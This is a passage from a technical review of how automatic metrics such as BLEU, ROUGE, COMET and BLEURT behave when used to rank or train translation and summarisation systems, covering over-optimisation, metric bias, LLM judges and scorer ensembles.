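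These rankers captured between 5 and 12 per cent of the gain available over the ordinary output. By the same measure, SimCLS captured about 23 per cent of the available ROUGE-1 gain on CNN/DailyMail. Vassertail and Levy suggest that the larger improvements in earlier work may come partly from big pre-trained networks and additional text. They cite a 2021 ranker by Ann Lee, Michael Auli and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a large pre-trained network that learned from BLEU to score candidates relative to one another. Its gains were smaller without the extra training sentences its developers had made by machine-translating target-language text back into the source language.

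The ranker in the second row of the table never sees the source, so it can't check whether a translation is accurate, but it still achieved about half of the full ranker's improvement. Part of what it learned was fluency, since 87 per cent of the time it could tell an original sentence from a copy with a few neighbouring words shuffled. It also learned style. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined 400 of its choices, about 30 per cent used contractions where the ordinary output did not, such as "they're" for "they are". The texts were TED talks, and they think the ranker had learned to prefer the spoken style.

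Contractions raise BLEU because the references contain them, whether or not readers care. They are harmless and may even suit a talk, but a summary ranker could pick up similar features from ROUGE. It is unknown how much of the BLEU gain came from such features and how much from better translation. Neither Bhattacharyya and colleagues nor Vassertail and Levy had people rate the chosen translations or scored them with a second metric.

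### Selecting by expected BLEU

People have rated translations selected by expected BLEU, which an ideal ranker trained on BLEU would predict. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 translations of each news sentence from one generator. They selected among these by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each translation against the generator's other samples instead of references. They repeated the selection with several metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference.

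Professional translators then marked every error. A minor error counts 1 point and a major one 5, so lower scores are better. These are the results for English to German:

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output (beam search) | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Selected by expected BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Selected by expected BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Written by a person | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

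Selection by BLEU from a pool of 1,000 did no measurable harm. The error score fell slightly, both here and from German to English, though neither improvement was statistically significant. One reason is that selection changed the output little. With the ordinary output as the reference, the BLEU-selected translations had a BLEU of 77.0, compared with 39.8 for those selected by BLEURT. A translation needs the most common wording to match many possible references at once, and the generator's ordinary output already has it.

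The result from Freitag and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about rankers trained on surface metrics, because these rankers also have to choose without the reference. Stiennon and colleagues used the reference when they selected summaries by ROUGE. However, Freitag and colleagues averaged BLEU over the generator's own samples. A ranker trained on human references could move further from the generator's usual wording, which could improve or reduce quality.

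Selecting translations by BLEURT significantly reduced errors from English to German, even though BLEU fell by nearly nine points. Judged by BLEU alone, the best machine output would have looked very poor. A learned metric also proved useful in *RMBR* (2022), where three annotators ranked four versions of 500 translations from German and the version selected by COMET came first. Like BLEURT, COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings, but it takes the source sentence as input as well as the reference.

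### When the metric rises and quality falls

The benefit of BLEURT depended on the generator. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator about a quarter of the size, again drawing 1,000 candidates and selecting by BLEURT. Professional translators rated the selected translations from 0 to 6.

| Generator | BLEURT, before and after selection | Human rating, before and after selection |
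|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |

With the smaller generator, the metric rose and quality fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. The smaller model's samples were worse both as candidates and as stand-ins for references. To separate the two effects, Freitag and colleagues used the small model's samples in one role and the large model's in the other. BLEURT was 76.2 when the small model supplied only the stand-in references and 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates, so the weak candidates lowered BLEURT more. A ranker's results on one generator's candidates may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another's.

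The clearest declines in quality occurred with metrics that score a translation without any reference. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares two such rankers on four test sets, with up to 200 candidates per sentence. One ranker simply takes the candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that sees only the source and the translation. The other combines four reference-free metrics, including COMET-QE, with the generator's log-probability. Its five weights come from Och's method, with COMET in place of BLEU as the score to maximise. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5:

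| Test set | Ordinary output | COMET-QE alone | Combination tuned to COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English to Russian, news | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| English to German, talks | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| English to French, talks | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

Both rankers raised COMET on all four test sets. Human ratings fell on all four with COMET-QE alone but rose on all four with the combination, significantly on the two sets of talks. In an expert count of errors in the Russian translations, the ordinary output had 49 critical errors, COMET-QE's choices had 80, and the combination's had 45.

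Freitag and colleagues also found that some of COMET-QE's choices had nothing to do with the source sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has a safeguard against such candidates, because an unrelated sentence won't resemble the other samples, but a ranker that scores each candidate separately has none. SimCLS also scores candidates separately, but it is probably less likely to have this problem. Its candidates come from diverse beam search, which rarely produces a summary of some other article, whereas Freitag and colleagues drew unrestricted samples.

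Of the systems here with human ratings, the tuned combination is the most similar to a summary ranker. It is trained to maximise a reference-based metric on sentences that have references, and then chooses translations without using references. Its success shows that training a ranker this way can improve quality as judged by people. But COMET is a much better proxy for quality than ROUGE, and a ranker with only five weights has little capacity to exploit the proxy's faults.

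### Wrong years and hotel reviews

Selection can also reveal a metric's blind spots, because it searches many outputs for ones the metric overrates. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used it to test COMET, with 100 samples per sentence. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The translation that COMET selected gives the year as 1980, although most of the samples had the right numbers. Another selected translation misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

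To find out how common this was, they checked every number in the selected translations:

| Metric used for selection | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (matches characters and words) | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

They then altered good translations and scored them against human references. For translations into English, changing one digit of a number lowered the COMET score by 0.041 on average, while misspelling an ordinary noun by one letter lowered it by 0.410, ten times as much. BLEU and chrF++, by contrast, were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in other nouns.

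Adding 61,000 deliberately corrupted examples to COMET's training data helped only partly. Translations selected with the retrained metric still had more number errors than those selected with BLEU. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pre-trained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that further training can't easily change this.

Training a generator on a metric can uncover stranger faults than selection does. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German system on BLEURT. The system wrote 12 candidates for each sentence, and training raised the probability of those with high BLEURT scores. Its BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent, but its BLEU score fell to zero. It had learned to translate many different sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful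 staff. Two versions of this review, identical except for one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

BLEURT doesn't use the source, so it can only compare the review with the reference. It gave the review 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.87 against "123". In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, translations by a system that had won the WMT competition averaged 0.74 on the same version of BLEURT. Yan and colleagues attribute the fault to the many hotel reviews in the translation data, which probably also influenced BLEURT's training. Training on BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, similarly made the model collapse into repeating "Mallorca!" over and over.

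No single sentence could score well on BLEU or ROUGE against every reference, because both metrics reward only words that occur in the reference. The hotel review is also a risk mainly when the generator is trained on a metric, as in the reinforcement learning experiments on ROUGE, because a ranker can choose it only if the generator happens to write it.

### Metric bias

Once people began to select translations by learned metrics, they commonly tested the result with a different learned metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked whether such tests are reliable. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 128 translations of each sentence, and selected among them with various metrics. For each of six language pairs, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages.

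Selecting translations by a single learned metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable word at each step. In four cases the selected translations were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored them significantly better. Raters judged the translations selected with MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric, to be worse than greedy output, but six other neural metrics scored them higher.

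One of the Chinese sentences reports a seller telling a customer who asked about an order that it has not been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. The greedy translation is clumsy but correct. The translation selected using MetricX reads well, but in it the sellers say they "don't have it in stock yet", which the source does not mention. The rater gave this translation 11 error points and the greedy one 1. MetricX predicted fewer errors for the incorrect translation than for the greedy one, and XCOMET, a metric from a different family, gave the incorrect translation a perfect score.

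For most language pairs, selecting translations by a single metric reduced accuracy, though it often improved fluency and style in the more widely used languages. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a benefit because translation systems were less fluent then, which left more room for selection to improve them. Gemini's greedy translations already had fewer errors than the professional references, so the harm from the metrics' biases could outweigh the small improvements that selection still made. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar in summarisation, where ROUGE agreed with people's judgements no better than chance once training on human preferences had improved the generator.

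Combining many metrics worked better. The best method ranked all 128 candidates by each metric, including surface metrics such as BLEU, and took the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy output, and it did best in five of the six language pairs. A candidate that exploits one metric's bias is unlikely to rank highly on all the others.

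Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examined how the scores become distorted. They selected from 20 candidates by a Tower-v2 translation model, using four metrics in turn. These are the average scores for three of them on English to Chinese:

| Method of selection | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| By expected BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
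| By expected COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| By expected BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

On one language pair, COMET and BLEURT scores each improved only when that metric was used for selection. On the other three pairs, selecting with either metric also raised the other's score, so comparing the two metrics alone would have been reassuring there.

The disagreement came from a minority of sentences. When Pombal and colleagues switched to a larger model without selecting by metric, COMET and the surface metric chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70 per cent of sentences. When they selected by COMET, that share fell to about 63 per cent, and most of the other sentences improved on COMET but got worse on chrF. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. Human scores from WMT showed the same distortion, so the gap can't be explained only by chrF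 giving good paraphrases low scores.

### Automatic and human rank at WMT

Selecting translations by metric has become common among entrants to the WMT translation competition. Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, report that 5 of the 19 systems in 2024, including the best overall, used COMET models for reranking, minimum Bayes risk decoding or both. One entry, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to select its translations, ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics. Human evaluators did not rank it first in every pair, and from English to Chinese, for example, they ranked GPT-4 first.

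This means only that Tower-v2's automatic rank was too high, not that it was a poor system. The organisers' automatic ranking combined two metrics. Neither was the version of COMET used for the selection, but both were neural metrics of a similar kind.

Pombal and colleagues then tested which metric would have compared Tower-v2 with its rivals most accurately. Their measure of accuracy equals 1 when a metric's scores and human judgements favour the same system in a pair, with equal confidence.

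| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (did the selecting) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The other neural metrics were no more accurate than COMET, which had been used to make the selection, and chrF was much worse. Every metric did worse on the strongest rivals, where a wrong ranking matters most. The last row shows a correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, which uses the other metrics to estimate what each translation's COMET score would have been without selection, based on how the scores relate in ordinary output. This version hardly improved on COMET, though one that used a different set of metrics did somewhat better.

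### How far the results apply to summaries

A translator has to convey everything in the source sentence, so two good translations differ mainly in wording. Two good summaries of an article can also differ in which facts they include. Low overlap with a reference translation therefore comes from either paraphrase or error, while a summary may also score badly on ROUGE because its writer thought something else was important. So word overlap should be a better measure of quality in translation, and a ranker that learned to predict it should do less harm there than in summarisation.

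In the English–German ratings by Freitag and colleagues, the human translation had a lower BLEU score than the machine's ordinary output but less than a fifth as many error points. The choice of reference translations affects the system that results from tuning. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes tuning a reranker once to ordinary references and once to paraphrases of them. BLEU scores against the paraphrases supported keeping a type of training data that the ordinary references would have ruled out, and dropping the combination of several models used in the original system. Reference summaries vary more than reference translations, so the choice of reference probably matters more for ROUGE.

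Another result from Freitag and colleagues supports the idea that a ranker can be better than the metric it learns from. Each test sentence had two human translations. Choosing the candidate closest to one of them and scoring it against the other gave an average BLEURT of about 0.777. Choosing the candidate closest on average to 1,000 machine samples, with no human reference, gave 0.790. A single human reference was a noisier guide than an average over many imperfect ones. For summaries, where editors' choices differ more, a ranker that learned expected ROUGE could gain even more by filtering out this noise.

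The findings on metric bias apply fairly directly to summarisation, because ROUGE and BERTScore can also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Liu and colleagues took BRIO's rise in BERTScore as reassurance, but that kind of check failed in translation. A fall in a surface metric is also weak evidence of harm, since BLEU fell sharply both when raters liked the translations chosen using BLEURT and when they did not like those chosen using MetricX-QE.

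A ranker trained on ROUGE may share COMET's insensitivity to numbers. ROUGE registers a wrong year as a missing word, but at test time a neural network, the ranker, chooses the summary. SimCLS uses RoBERTa as its ranker, and COMET uses a multilingual version of the same model. If Amrhein and Sennrich are right that such networks barely distinguish one number from another, a ranker could fail to penalise a wrong figure that ROUGE would have penalised. This would be easy to test by changing a single digit in a candidate summary and measuring how much the ranker's score changes.

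## Experiments that replace or repair the training signal

BRIO's training method needs only a ranked list of candidates, so researchers can replace the ROUGE order and leave the rest unchanged. BRIDO instead ranked candidates mainly by their agreement with one another. Other groups have used a language model's judgement or the facts that several summaries share. Researchers can also keep word overlap but compare the candidates with better references. Each of these signals is still a proxy, so only a held-out measure can show whether quality improved.

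### Rankings by a language model

In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried two kinds of judgement by OpenAI models. One is GPTScore, the average log-probability per word that a large model assigns to a summary given the article. BRIO scores candidates in nearly the same way, but with the small model's own probabilities.

They first fine-tuned BART on about 10,000 GPT-3.5 summaries. They then continued training either with the ordinary word-by-word method on summaries by a version of GPT-3, or with BRIO's loss on candidates ranked by that model's GPTScore. The second method used only 100 articles with eight candidates each.

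| System on CNN/DailyMail | GPTScore | ROUGE-1 against GPT-3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BART, original references | −0.789 | 46.85 |
| BART, ordinary training on GPT-3's summaries | −0.420 | 59.50 |
| BART, BRIO's loss with GPTScore | −0.318 | 56.21 |
| GPT-3 itself | −0.271 | 100 |

The improvement from −0.420 to −0.318 means that GPT-3 assigned each word a typical probability of 73 per cent instead of 66 per cent. ROUGE-1 fell by more than three points, even though the references were GPT-3's own summaries. By themselves, these figures show only that the small model learned to write text to which GPT-3 assigns high probability.

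The other kind of judgement, GPTRank, comes from prompting a language model with the whole list of candidates for an explanation followed by a ranking. Liu, Shi and colleagues trained one BART model on GPT-3.5's rankings and another on GPT-4's. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred both small models' summaries to its own. GPT-4, however, preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those of the model trained on GPT-4's rankings.

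The co-authors then compared pairs of summaries of 50 articles themselves. A tie counts as a win for both systems.

| First system | Second system | Wins for first | Wins for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, original references | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 49 |
| BART, ordinary training on GPT-4's summaries | BART, BRIO's loss with GPT-4's rankings | 17 | 39 |
| BART, ordinary training on Llama-2's summaries | BART, BRIO's loss with Llama-2's summaries as references | 22 | 31 |
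| BART, BRIO's loss with Llama-2's summaries as references | GPT-3.5 | 25 | 28 |

Excluding ties, the experts preferred the model trained on GPT-4's rankings to its ordinary counterpart by 33 to 11, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The preferred model's ROUGE-1 against GPT-4's summaries was 4.6 points lower (58.65 versus 63.22), so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected it.

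Crowd workers judged the model trained on GPT-4's rankings less favourably than the experts did. On 100 articles, it won or tied 39 comparisons with GPT-3.5, while the ordinary model won or tied 41. It did somewhat better than the ordinary model on covering the important content and somewhat worse on coherence. This comparison between the two models is indirect, and the workers hardly agreed with one another, but it makes the experts' result less certain.

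The results for the Llama-2 models help show how far GPT-4 can be trusted as an evaluator. To train these models, Liu, Shi and colleagues generated about 280,000 reference summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and ranked the candidates by how closely their content matched the references. GPT-4 preferred the resulting small model to GPT-3.5, but the experts split 25 to 28, too close to favour either. None of the small model's training signal came from GPT-4, so training on GPT-4's judgements can't explain why GPT-4 preferred it. GPT-4 seems to overrate something in these summaries that the experts valued less.

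A closer check of the judges explains some of this. On two of the harder comparisons, GPT-4's agreement with the experts' majority vote was only 0.105, where zero is chance. A single crowd worker scored 0.062 and GPTScore −0.029. The experts themselves agreed only 55 per cent of the time, so no judge could have matched them closely. GPT-4 also chose the second summary in 74 per cent of comparisons and reversed its decision in 51 per cent when the order was swapped. A judge that chose the second summary as often but ignored the content would have reversed at least 61 per cent, so GPT-4's choices carried a little information.

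Comparing summaries directly helped Landesberg's judge break ties, but it also introduces an error. If the candidates appear in random order, this error is mostly noise, which training on many examples can average out, unlike a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature. When Liu, Shi and colleagues trained a larger model, FLAN-T5, on GPT-4's rankings, it scored well with GPT-4 but wrote much longer summaries than the other systems, which made the score hard to interpret.

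### Ranking by shared facts

SCURank, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a language model without asking it to choose. The model splits every candidate into short statements of a single fact. A program then groups statements with similar meanings, and each fact earns as many points as there are statements in its group. A candidate's score is

$$\frac{\text{total points of its facts}}{\sqrt{\text{length in tokens}}}$$

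Tokens are words or pieces of words. Suppose a candidate of 49 tokens has three facts worth 9, 7 and 4 points. Its score is 20/7, or 2.86. If it grew to 81 tokens by adding two facts found in no other candidate, worth 1 point each, the score would fall to 22/9, or 2.44. If the extra tokens instead added one fact worth 8 points, the score would rise to 28/9, or 3.11.

SCURank also ranks candidates by agreement, but between facts instead of words, and it has the same weakness when most candidates share a mistake. Its rankings are more repeatable than GPT-4o mini's, however. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the candidates and ranked them again, the rank correlation between runs was 0.66 for SCURank and only 0.17 for GPT-4o mini.

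They then trained BART with BRIO's loss on 1,000 articles, using either nine summaries by nine language models or candidates from a single model. They tested the results against the summaries that freelance writers wrote for Zhang and colleagues. The table shows ROUGE-1 with the standard deviation over five training runs, or ten for XSum.

| Ranking used in training | CNN/DailyMail, nine models | CNN/DailyMail, one model | XSum, nine models |
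|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 43.8 ± 0.83 | 42.3 ± 0.11 | 45.3 ± 0.11 |
| ROUGE | 43.2 ± 0.23 | 43.3 ± 0.56 | 43.9 ± 1.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.8 ± 1.12 | 43.0 ± 0.35 | 44.2 ± 1.67 |
| SCURank | 44.8 ± 0.28 | 44.3 ± 0.87 | 45.4 ± 0.26 |

Ranking by ROUGE gained a point when the candidates came from one model. When they came from nine strong models, the score fell by 0.6 on CNN/DailyMail, which is within the variation between runs. The drop of 1.4 on XSum is too large to be explained by that variation, but ROUGE-L rose there from 31.5 to 32.5 and BERTScore from 70.6 to 71.1. SCURank led on ROUGE-1 in all three columns, though its lead over ordinary training on XSum was only 0.1. The variation between runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run used the same 54 CNN/DailyMail articles or 53 XSum articles.

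This fits the earlier evidence that ROUGE can filter out an ordinary generator's mistakes but does little better than chance at ranking good summaries of similar quality.

The ROUGE-ranked models also copied much more. With candidates from nine models, the passages they copied from CNN/DailyMail articles averaged 16.3 words, compared with 6.7 for SCURank and 2.1 for the human-written summaries. By contrast, BRIO made BART copy less when it trained on the original references. The ROUGE-ranked models may have copied more because the nine models phrase the same fact differently, and the wording they are most likely to share is the article's own. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

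The human evaluation covers 30 articles from each dataset, with three crowd workers per article. Workers rated summaries from the SCURank model as more faithful, concise and complete than those from the model trained on GPT-4o mini's rankings. The difference in completeness was statistically significant on both datasets. On XSum, workers preferred the SCURank model's summary overall for 40 per cent of the articles and the other model's for 20 per cent, with the rest tied. This is held-out evidence that SCURank improves on ranking by GPT-4o mini, but the evaluation did not include the models trained with ROUGE or without any ranking.

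Three newer language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, also preferred the SCURank summaries. However, they were prompted to judge which summary was richer in information and more focused on the important points. SCURank rewards much the same qualities, so the models' preferences are weaker evidence of quality than three agreeing judges would normally provide.

### Word overlap with stronger references

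The best case for surface metrics as a training signal comes from outside summarisation. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward for training language models to follow general instructions. They first checked how often BLEU agreed with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The Chatbot Arena dataset has no reference answers, so language models wrote them.

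| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU still reached more than 72 per cent agreement. These figures are far above ROUGE's 57.7 per cent agreement with labellers on Reddit summaries, but the task was easier because the two answers came from different models and Chang and colleagues had removed ties. A ranker compares candidates from one generator, which are usually closer in quality.

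For training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and answers with above-average BLEU scores became more probable. The 5,000 prompts were those on which the untrained model's BLEU was lowest. GPT-4.1 mini then graded the trained models on four benchmarks, with these average results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 |
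| Imitating the references, as many steps as the BLEU training | 45.8 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 |

BLEU training clearly improved a measure that it did not optimise directly, but it did no better than imitating the same references for the same number of steps. With the 3-billion-parameter version, imitation scored higher, 37.7 to 33.8. Jiang and colleagues also found that a BLEU reward helped less than ordinary fine-tuning.

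In a separate check of factual claims against web searches, the BLEU-trained model did better than the other two trained models on two question sets and about as well as the reward-model version on a third. Two co-authors also compared the answers of the BLEU-trained model and the reward-model version to 120 prompts. One co-author judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the second did so in 52.5 per cent. Both figures include ties, so they suggest that the two rewards are roughly equal, but they do not show how much either improved on the untrained model.

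This result contrasts with the broken sentences that ROUGE rewards produced in 2017 and 2019. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. Using BLEU may also have helped, because a stray matching word adds little to the score unless its neighbours also match, whereas ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words.

### Why the references can matter more than the metric

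Chang and colleagues also varied the references and the metric separately, using 1,000 prompts. The answers supplied with the training data, about half of them written by people, gave an average benchmark score of 45.3. References by five other sources gave the following results:

| Source of the references | Average score with BLEU as the reward |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
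| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini's references were useless for training, although Gemini was among the strongest of these models. This is probably because its answers averaged about 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512. A useful reference therefore has to be good and also one that the trained model can come close to matching.

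Changing the metric had a smaller effect. With five references per prompt, BLEU and BERTScore both gave 44.2, while a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. Without Gemini, the scores for different references would range over about four points instead of eleven, so the choice of references would matter only somewhat more than the choice of metric.

A simple model shows why references have such influence. Suppose that quality is a weighted sum of a summary's features, and that training moves every feature a fraction ε of the way from the current output to the reference. Quality then changes by

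$$\varepsilon\,(q_{\text{reference}} - q_{\text{current}})$$

Whether training a ranker on similarity to a reference improves or harms quality depends only on whether the reference is better than what the system already writes. If the references are worse, even a perfect measure of similarity does harm, while a crude one can help if they are better.

The model underestimates BRIO's coverage rating. In the RoSE ratings, workers gave BART's summaries 3.52 for coverage of the article and gave the original references 2.94. BRIO moved roughly 40 per cent of the way from BART towards the references on several automatic measures, which would predict a rating of 3.29, but its actual rating was 3.49. BRIO seems to have learned some of the references' features without their worst ones. For example, it avoided the phrase "click here".

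Direct evidence also comes from summarisation, where experts compared model summaries with GPT-3.5's in a study by Liu, Shi and colleagues. BART trained on the original references won or tied 2 of 50 comparisons, while BART trained word by word on GPT-4's summaries won or tied 18. Neither model used a ranking loss, so this gain came from better references and the additional training on them.

### Ensembles of scorers

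Another approach leaves the labels alone and trains several scorers instead of one. An output that exploits a quirk of one scorer may then get ordinary scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The third is

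$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

With three scorers and λ = 0.5, the methods can disagree about which of two outputs is better:

| Output | Individual scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| B | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A single generous scorer is enough to make A win on the average, but B wins by the other two methods.

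Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They trained five 44-million-parameter scorers on its labels and used them to select from up to 12,500 answers. They combined the scores in three ways, a plain average and two more cautious methods, and all three ended about 30 per cent above the average single scorer. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people, the advantage grew to about 75 per cent. With these noisy labels, quality eventually declined under the plain average but not under the two cautious methods. Four or five scorers gave most of the benefit.

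The ROUGE rankings used to train a ranker are noisy too, so an ensemble could help it predict ROUGE. The ensemble could not correct ROUGE's faults, because scorers trained on the same rankings all learn the same faults. Coste and colleagues could not have observed this problem, because the large model that labelled the training data also judged the results.

The arithmetic of averaging gives the limit. If each of k scorers has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the average has an error variance of

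$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With c = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for training. As an ensemble of unbiased scorers grows, the model moves towards the true objective, but if the scorers share a bias, the model converges on what their biased average rewards.

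Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the scorers' independence matters, partly on summaries of Reddit posts. They pre-trained five copies of a language model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. The resulting scorers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two scorers built from different pre-trained copies chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

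| Scorer, choosing from up to 64 summaries | Wins against the generator's ordinary output |
|---|---|
| One scorer | 85.3% |
| Five scorers with the same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five scorers with different pre-training | 90.0% |

A larger scorer trained on the same preference data decided the wins, so it may share their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen these data, also favoured the ensemble with different pre-training, but no human raters took part.

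When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles as rewards in reinforcement learning, some faults remained. Summaries of the Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied, although people's preferences in the training data only slightly favoured length and copying. With a reward for factual consistency on XSum, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of each ensemble shared these tendencies, so disagreement among them did not reveal the faults.

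Pre-training five separate scorers takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one network three outputs, each acting as a scorer. This reached about the same quality as three separate networks, as judged by a larger model. Since the outputs share nearly all of the network, they probably share many errors too.

### Combining different signals

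Scorers trained on different signals should share fewer errors, as in machine translation, where combining many metrics worked better than any single one. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined ROUGE with a reward that needs no reference summary. A language model lists the main topics of each source document and of the generated summary, and the reward measures how well the topics match. A second reward keeps the summary near a target length. The results below are for a generator with half a billion parameters on Multi-News, a dataset of related news articles.

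| Training | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 43.24 | 0.852 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.43 | 0.849 |
| Topic reward | 39.62 | 0.845 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.51 | 0.857 |

Training on the ROUGE reward alone gave a lower ROUGE-1 than imitation, while combining the ROUGE and topic rewards came out slightly ahead on both metrics. GPT-4.1 preferred the combined model's summaries to the imitation model's in 78 of 100 comparisons with the summaries in one order and 71 in the other. The model trained on the topic reward alone won 64 and 57. Adding ROUGE seems to have helped on this dataset, but on a second one, of scientific abstracts, it made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's preferences. Li and colleagues did not have people compare the summaries, but two of them read 200 and found none that merely repeated topic words.

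A combined signal can also match human preferences more often without training a better model. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the average of BLEU and a reward model matched users' preferences more often than either did alone. But when each was used as the reward for training on the same 1,000 prompts, the resulting models scored 43.9 with the combination, 45.3 with BLEU and 44.1 with the reward model.

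### Limits on selection

A developer can also keep a flawed scorer and use it less. In reinforcement learning, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

$$R - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

With β = 0.01, the penalty takes 0.05 points from an answer that has become 100 times as probable, and with β = 0.2 it takes 0.92. With a single scorer, Coste and colleagues needed the larger value to prevent a decline in quality, and it removed much of the possible improvement. With a conservative ensemble of scorers, 0.01 was enough and removed almost none. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the scorer's errors and that it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

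In best-of-n selection, the corresponding limit is the number of candidates, n. Selecting from 12,500 answers gives a distance from the generator of about 8.4, compared with 1.8 for the 16 candidates of SimCLS. Rankers like SimCLS are already tightly limited, so reducing n further would mostly lose benefits. With only eight candidates, Li and colleagues raised ROUGE-1 on Multi-News by selecting on the topic score, from 27.22 to 29.27 for the untrained generator and from 39.62 to 40.95 for the one trained on topics. The selection did not use ROUGE, so ROUGE served as a held-out measure. However, BERTScore fell slightly for the trained generator, from 0.845 to 0.842.
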